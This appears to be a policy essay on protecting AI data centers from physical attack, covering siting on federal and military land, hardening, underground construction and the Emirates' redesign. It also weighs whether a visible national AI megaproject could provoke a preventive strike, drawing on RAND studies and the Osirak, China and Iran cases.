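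The department asked for proposals at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but then turned them down, at least for now. One of the two tracts there includes part of the site of a Manhattan Project enrichment plant. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that in August the department was concentrating on signing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio, which was not one of the original four sites. At Idaho National Laboratory, the department wanted projects that needed no direct government funding and had expected to choose a developer in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*.

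Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the sites would "strengthen our national security", but in the same sentence he talked about the power grid and energy costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Energy Department Picks Federal Sites for AI Data Center Development*. The Paducah announcement is about jobs, cheaper electricity and winning the AI race, and does not mention guards or vetting. *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, lists speed and overcoming local opposition as the motives.

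The armed forces have offered land too. In October 2025 the Air Force invited developers to lease about 3,100 acres on five bases, and the Army has made similar offers. Trump's July order directed the defense department to lease base land for projects that would help with its energy, workforce and mission needs, as long as they didn't endanger the base. Security was therefore more a condition of these leases than a reason for them.

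### What a base adds

Data centers on federal land do not necessarily get government guards. A private developer at a former uranium plant may have to hire its own, while a developer on an active military base gets a fence, armed patrols and checks on everyone who enters. Thousands of construction workers would have to go through those checks, which are much less thorough than the vetting for classified work.

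The military may also be able to stop drones from reaching a data center on its base. American law generally forbids private companies to jam drones or shoot them down, because drones count as aircraft and jamming interferes with other people's radio signals. The military can do both to protect many of its own sites. This may be the most useful thing a base offers, since companies can build fences and hire guards on their own land.

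Most military bases in the United States have no missile defenses of their own, and the existing national system is designed to stop only a small number of long-range missiles.

Bases usually don't have much electricity to spare either. Most buy power from the same grid as everyone else, and their backup generators are far too small for a gigawatt campus, so the developer has to bring its own supply. The plan at Savannah River is to build about 2 gigawatts of generation on the site, twice what the data center would use, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear energy. A nuclear reactor would make a strike on such a campus much more dangerous for the surrounding area, though that danger might also deter an attacker.

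A base is also an obvious military target. A commercial data center doesn't lose its legal protection just because it rents land from the military, but missiles aimed at the base's runway may hit it. The Emirates' planned AI campus is near an air base that hosts American troops and came under attack in 2026.

*Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) argues that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face in a war. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, governments should, as far as feasible, keep military objectives out of densely populated areas and keep civilians away from military objectives. A military AI project on a remote base is consistent with both rules, but a commercial cloud data center that serves banks and hospitals would be harder to reconcile with the second if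 it were next to a military runway.

### Hardening the buildings

Cloud companies plan for storms, fires and power cuts, but *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that nobody designed their data centers to face military threats. It adds that the largest are as big as small cities. The Council on Foreign Relations blames data centers' vulnerability on their size, fixed locations and interdependent systems. It contrasts them with the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October 2026. The Council thinks governments and companies can still reduce the risk, and that different forms of hardening address different parts of the problem.

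The cheapest protection is spare equipment. Suppose a building needs ten cooling units, and each has a 2% chance of being out of order on a given day. With exactly ten units, the building is short of cooling on about 18% of days; with twelve, on about 0.15%. These figures hold only if the units fail independently, and one explosion can destroy several that stand together.

Spares therefore protect against attack only if the owner keeps some of them well away from the rest. Spares in a distant warehouse won't keep the campus running during an attack, but they could make repairs much faster. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, warns that shortages of copper, transformer steel or optical parts would slow data centers and military projects at the same time. A country might find replacements hardest to buy in the kind of crisis that leads to an attack.

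The next measure is to put more space between buildings, so that one explosion or fire damages only one of them. Models can still be trained this way, since Google already trains them across campuses many kilometers apart. Land and cable cost little compared with chips. A larger campus is harder to guard, but its fence lengthens more slowly than its area grows. Meta's Hyperion campus covers about 28 times as much ground as the original Colossus site in Memphis, yet if both were square, its fence would be only about five times as long.

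Concrete is more useful against drones and flying fragments than against large missiles. Ukraine first protected its large transformers from fragments with stone-filled wire baskets, then built concrete shelters meant to withstand drones. Shelters strong enough for missiles were far slower and more expensive to build. A data center could protect its transformers the same way, but it couldn't seal its cooling towers in concrete, because they need a large flow of air. A strong roof also does little to prevent damage from fire or the water used to put it out.

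### Defense against drones

Air defense can protect the whole campus, but it has to stop nearly everything. The table shows the chance that at least one drone gets through, assuming each drone has the same independent chance of being stopped.

| Drones in the attack | Defense stops 90% | Defense stops 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% |

A real defense would probably do worse against 50 drones than in the table, because it can run out of interceptors. Air defense is still well worth having if the buildings are far apart. If 20 drones attack and the defense stops 90%, an average of two get through. If each disables one of ten separate buildings, the campus keeps 80% of its compute. Without the defense, 20 drones might disable every building. Air defense is much less useful for a compact campus that two hits could shut down.

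Ballistic missiles are harder to stop than drones, and hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver on the way, are harder still. Hendrycks and colleagues state that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from them. Ukraine has reported shooting some down with American Patriot interceptors, so the claim is too strong if it means that nobody can ever stop one. It is close to true for a determined attack by a major power, because Patriot batteries are scarce, each protects a limited area, and a government would have to take them away from cities and bases.

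### Who would pay

A company has good reason to protect its data centers from thieves, but much less reason to spend billions preparing for a war that might never happen. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) therefore asks Congress to update security rules for data centers as part of a simpler federal system for building them. It argues that data centers become more valuable targets as government agencies rely on AI for everyday decisions and emergencies. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told a House subcommittee that the resilience of data centers should get as much attention as the debate about building them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*. *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (Rajic, 2026) likewise calls on policymakers to consider protecting the buildings.

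CSIS proposes giving companies better intelligence, because even those with staff who have security clearances say what they get is often thin, inconsistent or late. This would cost little, and a few days' warning could be enough to copy a model's weights somewhere safer. CSIS also suggests that the government could act as a backup insurer for war losses. Insurance would help a company rebuild, but it could also give the company less reason to harden the site. The government could avoid this by insuring only companies that met a standard.

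### Going underground

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a state that wants to protect its bid for superintelligence would consider building its data centers underground. They estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, adding several years, and would raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They give no source for either estimate.

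The estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long looks reasonable for a site that has to be dug from scratch. If an ordinary campus takes 18 months, an underground one would take four and a half to seven and a half years. The American command center inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, took about five years, from 1961 to 1966, and its generators supply only about 10 megawatts. Iran probably needed about as long to get its Fordow enrichment plant working. In the Second World War, the underground aircraft plant at Kematen was still unfinished after five times as long as it had taken to build a comparable factory in a forest.

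An existing mine could save much of that time, as Germany found with its rocket factory at Mittelwerk. Lefdal, a data center in a former Norwegian mine, has about 120,000 square meters of space and a planned capacity of around 200 megawatts, and it uses cold fjord water for cooling. A government that already had a large, dry mine near a river and a strong power connection might finish years sooner than the estimate, but there can't be many such places.

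The cost estimate is less convincing. At Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 2,000 square meters per 10 megawatts, a gigawatt data center would need about 200,000 square meters. With ceilings 10 meters high, builders would have to remove 2 million cubic meters of rock, or a little over 5 million tons. Digging Switzerland's Gotthard Base Tunnel removed about 28 million tons, and the whole railway tunnel cost about 12 billion Swiss francs. At the same cost per ton, the space for a gigawatt data center would cost between 2 and 3 billion francs.

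Wide caverns are harder to build than narrow tunnels, and the site would also need strong doors, ventilation and mountings to protect the chips from shock. But even if all this cost five times as much as the digging alone, it would add only about a quarter to the price of an ordinary campus. The Paducah project costs about $55 billion per gigawatt, including its power supply. At that rate, a 5-gigawatt campus would cost almost $280 billion above ground. The figure of "several hundred billion" therefore reflects the size of the project more than the cost of burying it.

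Cooling is a bigger difficulty than digging. The flow of water needed to carry away the heat is

flow = heat / (heat capacity of water × temperature rise).

Removing a gigawatt of heat from an underground data center with water that warms by 10°C takes about 24 cubic meters of water per second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. The water has to release its heat into the air, a river or the sea, so part of the cooling system stays outside. The power supply does too, unless the project buries its own power station. A strike on either could stop a training run without damaging the chips. Burial would still be valuable, because the chips are the most expensive part of the campus and the owner could use them again after repairing the rest.

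The delay in building an underground site could be a bigger problem than the expense, because the site might be too small for a frontier training run by the time it opened. If the largest AI campus kept growing at its recent pace, it would be about 28 times larger after four years. Growth that fast is unlikely, but even a doubling would be a problem for an underground site, which Hendrycks and colleagues think would be extremely hard to enlarge for ten times as many chips.

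Depth doesn't guarantee safety either. In June 2025 the United States dropped a dozen of its largest penetrating bombs on Fordow, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said soon afterwards that the centrifuges there were no longer working. Very few countries have such bombs or the aircraft to carry them, so burial would protect a site from most attackers. But it wouldn't protect against hackers or dishonest staff, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, and the site would be exposed throughout its long construction.

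### What the Emirates are changing

The United Arab Emirates is the first country reported to be redesigning a huge AI campus because of a war. It had planned 5 gigawatts of data centers on a single 26-square-kilometer campus in Abu Dhabi. The project will now probably become a network of sites across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six anonymous sources.

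The sources expect the first gigawatt, the $30 billion Stargate UAE cluster, to stay where it is but be redesigned to protect it from air attack, and the later phases to be built elsewhere. The redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and is likely to include blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling systems. Officials are considering building some of the data centers underground. They may put those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains, which are mainly in the north and northeast of the Emirates.

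Nobody has published a final plan, and Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect the cost or schedule. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details. If the sources are right, the choices make fairly good engineering sense. The Emirates would disperse most of its compute, defend what it has already started building, and put facilities that hold secrets inside mountains, since these can be much smaller than a training campus.

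Dispersal has limits in such a small country, because every new site would still be within range of Iranian missiles.

### Two reasons to build far from cities

The Lowy Institute's *When war reaches cloud AI becomes target* points out that data centers are usually near cities because they need good supplies of power and water, and that this puts residents at risk. Hendrycks and colleagues want to spare cities by moving large data centers to remote areas, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. People who want to harden data centers may also favor remote land because it has room for separate buildings and a wide perimeter, and because approaching strangers or drones are easier to notice there.

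The two groups agree about the location but want opposite results. Suppose, with invented figures, that the project would do 100 units of harm to a rival. The rival would suffer 60 units from attacking it near a city, because killing many civilians would probably bring severe retaliation, and 30 from attacking it in a desert.

| Site | Chance that an attack works | Cost of attacking | Expected gain to the attacker |
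|---|---|---|---|
| Near a city, not hardened | 50% | 60 | −10 |
| Remote, not hardened | 50% | 30 | +20 |
| Remote, hardened | 20% | 30 | −10 |

Moving the project from the city to the desert makes an attack more attractive, and hardening it there makes an attack unattractive again. Hendrycks and colleagues favor the unhardened desert site (second row) because it makes the threat of attack believable, while supporters of hardening favor the hardened one (third row). In this example, the project is no safer in the city (first row) than at the hardened desert site, and keeping it in the city relies on residents as a shield, which is hard to defend morally and goes against the rule about keeping military objectives away from civilians.

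An attack on a remote data center could still kill people, especially during construction. The Paducah campus is expected to create about 8,000 construction jobs but only 600 permanent ones, so a strike on an unfinished campus of that size could kill far more people than a strike on a finished one. Remote siting would limit deaths most if the attacker waited until the builders had left, but mutual sabotage depends on acting before a project has succeeded.

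A rival can't tell the owner's purpose from the location alone, and the owner can change its mind later. A government might build in the desert, promise to leave the campus exposed, and then bring in air defenses within weeks. Burying the campus would take years, so a rival would have much longer to decide how to respond.

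## Whether visible pooling would provoke a preventive attack

A rival might attack a government's remote AI campus before it is finished, even if that government has no plan to harm anyone. Such a preventive attack would be meant to stop the country from becoming stronger later. It could happen without either side being aggressive or badly informed.

### Why a promise may not be enough

In 1914 some German leaders expected Russia to finish rearming by about 1917, and they preferred a war soon to a war later. War destroys things that two governments in this position could have divided in a deal. The standard explanation for why they may not make one, from the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, is that the rising country can't credibly promise not to demand new terms once the balance of power has shifted. The declining country may therefore fight while its chances are still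 good.

The inequality for attacking a project can include such a deal. A rival has reason to attack if

p × L > c + G,

where p, L and c are again the attack's chance of success, the rival's expected loss from the project and the cost of attacking, and G is the value of anything the other country hands over now in return for peace. Suppose L is 100, p is 50% and c is 20. A concession worth more than 30 today would make attacking a bad choice. A promise to share the project's benefits in ten years might be worth 60 on paper, but it adds nothing to G if the rival expects the owner to break it.

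### What a rival would weigh

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash 2025), a RAND study, lists the variables that push a state toward preventive war and applies them to AGI. As quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark 2025), they are the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. A visible national project affects all four variables.

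Visible pooling would make the shift in power look larger and closer, because governments don't usually gather most of a country's chips for ordinary commercial products. But to attack, a rival would also have to believe that AGI quickly brings power, and *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, gives reasons to doubt that it does. The country that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence more cheaply than by other means, and it might sometimes fail. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

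An attack would also work better against a pooled project. Losing a campus that held nearly all its compute might delay a country by one to three years, enough to tempt a rival six months behind. However, an attack is worth less to a declining state if it only postpones the decline.

Visible pooling would make an attack easier in some ways and riskier in others. The attacker would need fewer weapons, and a remote site would mean fewer deaths. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. A guarded government compound doesn't look harmless the way a commercial data center does, so bombing it might cause less outrage abroad. But it would also be a direct attack on the other government, which would find it harder not to respond.

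Whether conflict seems inevitable depends on the wider US-China relationship. If China's leaders expect a war over Taiwan, or expect the United States to make extreme demands once it is stronger, waiting would only leave them in a weaker position. Washington would encourage such expectations by justifying the project as a way to beat China.

Burdette and Demelash analyze three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these to come quickly and last. Clark points out that teaching policymakers how powerful AI may become could therefore make them more willing to attack.

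The study also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, extends this finding from preventive wars to preventive attacks in general. The finding makes sense because a state that already has AGI knows the technology works and what it would lose by sharing it, and may have new weapons that make attacking easier. A state that is behind would have to risk a war with a stronger rival based on a forecast.

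If Burdette and Demelash are right, a successful American megaproject would endanger China's AI sites more than an unfinished one would endanger itself. Supporters of mutual sabotage mostly imagine the opposite case, in which the laggard attacks the leader.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives a strong reason to think L is smaller than many people fear. He argues that AGI would not undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is to let a weaker country destroy a stronger one's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's economy is tiny beside those of China, South Korea and the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A rival with AGI would be richer and better armed than its opponents, but the United States already has those advantages over North Korea.

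Fearon doubts that AGI could make a first strike safe or provide a nearly perfect defense. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into the country, and countries that feared such a shield would have strong reason to prepare other ways to deliver their weapons.

He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the side with more tanks, which should reassure a country that has fallen behind in AI.

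The auction is less reassuring for the owner of a megaproject. If China's leaders thought an American project threatened their survival, they might care more about stopping it than Americans cared about finishing it. They could attack and hope Washington would not bid higher. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes a similar point with the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war over what it saw as an unacceptable shift in power. It says such a gamble would be especially likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

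A decision to attack depends on what leaders believe AGI could do, whereas Fearon analyzes what it could actually do. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AGI makes one more likely to succeed. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Leaders who wrongly believed that their deterrent was failing could feel that fear as strongly as leaders who were right. In the same collection, Karl Mueller makes such beliefs central to his account of deterrence.

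### How Americans responded in an exercise

RAND has tested how people playing senior American officials would react to a rival's megaproject. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called "Two Moonshots". Participants first heard that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted the government's help.

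Participants spent much of the discussion on whether to believe either claim. They often recommended more investment, looser energy rules and giving AI companies access to sensitive government data, all of which would speed up American work. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to require bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants more worried about AI safety preferred an understanding with China, even if it meant giving up some of the American lead.

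These results fit Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on beliefs. They also suggest that a visible megaproject could provoke a crash program before it provoked an attack. But six runs with American participants are weak evidence about Washington and almost no evidence about Beijing, and people in an exercise don't face the real consequences of their decisions.

CNAS recommends a more direct test, an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The exercise would be useful, but Chinese planners who learned of it might reasonably conclude that Washington was considering an attack.

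### Delaney's 25%

Delaney breaks the case for mutual sabotage into three steps and gives each a probability. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Given that, he puts a 60% chance on China taking action that delays American AI by at least six months. Given both, he puts a 60% chance on the United States backing down instead of risking a world war. The product is

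0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252,

or about 25%.

The product of the first two probabilities, 42%, is the more relevant figure for this section's question. It covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, and Delaney thinks the extreme actions are much less likely, so it is not as far from Burdette and Demelash's "low" as it looks. If, for illustration, one in ten of these campaigns included missiles, the chance of a missile attack would be about 4%.

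The worrying part of the estimate is the 17% chance that China acts and the United States does not back down. The table varies Delaney's numbers, and its last row is a guess at how a visible national project might change them.

| Assumptions | China expects disempowerment | China acts | United States yields | China acts and the United States yields | China acts and the United States does not yield |
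|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's | 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% | 17% |
| All 10 points lower | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| All 10 points higher | 80% | 70% | 70% | 39% | 17% |
| Visible national project (invented) | 80% | 70% | 50% | 28% | 28% |

Modest changes to the inputs move Delaney's 25% to between 15% and 39%, so it is best read as "quite possible, but less likely than not". In the last row, the project frightens China more and is easier to damage, and the American government is less willing to stop because it has staked its prestige on the project. The headline figure hardly changes, but the chance of a confrontation rises from 17% to 28%.

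Delaney calls the steps "largely independent", but his calculation doesn't require them to be. He defines each probability as conditional on the steps before it, and multiplying conditional probabilities is valid even when the events are closely linked. The links matter when someone changes one number and leaves the rest alone. As Delaney notes, China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate. Suppose Washington convincingly threatens severe retaliation, which cuts the chance that it yields from 60% to 30%. The chance of a confrontation rises to 29% if nothing else changes, but only to about 20% if the threat also cuts the chance that China acts from 60% to 40%.

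The definitions also overlap a little. China's action counts only if it causes a six-month delay, so the probability for that step already includes the chance that sabotage fails. Delaney then cites that chance as a reason the United States might not yield. He may therefore be counting it twice, which would make 25% slightly too low.

### Osirak, China and Iran

Governments have faced a similar choice over rivals' nuclear programs, which also needed large plants and took years to build.

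In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. The target was a single, well-known building. Israel attacked before the reactor began operating because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material. Iraq was fighting Iran and could do little to retaliate.

The attack destroyed the reactor, but people still disagree about whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Osirak was poorly suited to making bomb material, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to commit to a secret weapons program based on enriching uranium. That program was much larger, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Defenders of the attack reply that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later.

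The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s and decided against it. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified records to reconstruct the debate. American satellites had photographed the main sites, but analysts misread some of the images. They expected a plutonium bomb, but China's first bomb used uranium from a plant they did not think was ready. President Kennedy was alarmed enough to have an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who wasn't interested. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, and that air strikes might miss important plants. That September, President Johnson's advisers rejected an unprovoked attack. China tested its bomb a month later, and the United States accepted it.

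China could not retaliate with nuclear weapons in 1964, but it had a huge army and was still formally allied with the Soviet Union. Even after it had the bomb, it was not completely safe from a preventive attack. During the border clashes of 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union struck China's nuclear sites, though the Soviet Union did not attack.

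In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, which were few and well known. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, but a ceasefire came within two weeks. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had delayed the nuclear program by one to two years, while the estimate in an early intelligence assessment was months. Iran then restricted inspections, and inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium that was fairly close to weapons grade.

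Less than a year later, the United States and Israel bombed Iran again, in a war with wider aims. American forces hit the construction site of a nuclear power plant in July 2026. This time Iran's retaliation was much more damaging and included the attacks on the Gulf's data centers. It is too early to know whether the strikes will end Iran's nuclear program or persuade its leaders that they need a bomb.

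In all three cases, the country considering an attack knew where the main sites were, so visibility alone doesn't explain the different decisions. Iraq and Iran had few important sites and limited means of retaliation, while China was large, and American officials weren't sure they had found everything. The United States and China today both resemble the China of 1964 in this respect, but they also have nuclear weapons. Putting most of a country's AI work on one campus would make its targets more like Iraq's, although the threat of retaliation would still be far greater.

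The attacks on Iraq and Iran were also followed by more secrecy. A country that bombed a visible AI project might face a dispersed and hidden one a few years later, with leaders more determined to finish it.

### What pooling itself adds

Some of the danger of a preventive attack comes from AI progress and would exist even if a country's chips stayed spread among competing companies. Pooling the chips also gives rivals a clearer signal of intent, fewer targets to hit and a deadline for attacking.

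Visible pooling may be a weaker signal than it seems. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as evidence of American state power, even though a private company had built it. If Beijing already regards American companies as an arm of the government, it will learn less from seeing them merge.

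Patell and Guest also point out that a rival would fear for its survival only if it believed that AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy other countries' independence. Suppose, with invented figures, that China puts the probabilities at 50%, 40% and 50%, each given the ones before. The combined chance is 10%. If a national project raised the 40% to 80%, the combined chance would double to 20%. To bring it back to 10%, the United States would have to halve China's estimate of the chance that the United States would misuse its advantage, from 50% to 25%.

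The smaller number of targets is a more certain effect, and the one the owner can most easily avoid. Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. A concentrated project would have to rely more on the threat of retaliation. Mueller points out that threatening to hit the attacker's AI sites in return may not be enough, because a country losing the race might gladly sacrifice its weaker project to destroy the leader's. The victim would then have to threaten something worse, which the attacker might not believe.

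A single large project creates a deadline for a rival if outsiders can estimate when it will open, as Israel could with the Osirak reactor. Five companies opening campuses at different times do not create one, because the danger doesn't begin in any particular month. If pooling also speeds up the work, the rival has less time to try diplomacy or mild sabotage before it must decide on harsher action. But a campus that takes two or three years to build also gives both governments plenty of notice that they need to talk.

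### When being visible helps

Sarah Kreps argues in the collection's opening paper that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. Leaders who can't judge a rival's progress may assume the worst. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could be safer, because the two sides would share a clearer understanding of the risks.

On this view, a large visible project could reassure rivals. A rival that can see where most of a country's chips are has less reason to fear a hidden program, and inspectors would have fewer places to visit. But a rival that can count the buildings without seeing what the chips are doing gets only the alarming information, so pooling is likely to reassure only if the owner allows some form of inspection. However, Mueller warns that transparency may improve a rival's ability to attack.

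Inspection would reduce uncertainty about the present, but preventive-war theory is about the future. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if it gained overwhelming power. They find that an ordinary promise would fall short because the gains from breaking it could be far larger than any penalty that seems serious today, and because the country's leaders might be replaced or change their minds once they had the power.

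Patell and Guest's stronger options would make abuse difficult rather than only discourage it. For example, a developer could train its models to respect other countries' sovereignty or build limits into the hardware. A single project would make such safeguards easier to install and easier for others to check, but it would also give one management the ability to remove them. Patell and Guest admit that the most effective mechanisms are speculative. They are more hopeful about realistic cases in which the rival is uncertain, because restraint would then only have to reduce the rival's fear enough to prevent an attack. The promise of restraint might also not have to be permanent if the rival expects to catch up.

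### The talks of autumn 2026

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on September 24 that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. The summit in Washington that week ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But the governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with another exchange by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

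*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese one says "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term. The wording could matter if a foreign analyst mistook an ordinary American AI program with "super intelligence" in its name for an attempt to build superintelligence.

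The leaders' attitudes may have done more than the talks to keep the risk low so far. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi says that it must develop under human control. Neither statement shows what either man privately expects, but a leader who doesn't believe that AI will transform the balance of power has little reason to start a war over it. If leaders came to believe that it will, RAND's game model suggests that talks could achieve more by addressing dangers both countries share, such as misuse by others or loss of control. In the model, the option of preemptive strikes makes the race less stable, but shared dangers can make cooperation worthwhile.

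An incident channel would be most useful after something had gone wrong. If a large training run failed for no obvious reason, or a fire broke out at an AI campus, one government could ask the other about it before assuming sabotage. Even a false denial would give both sides time to investigate. The channel wouldn't let either country check what the other's chips were doing. Nothing the two governments announced in September limits how much compute either may gather in one place.
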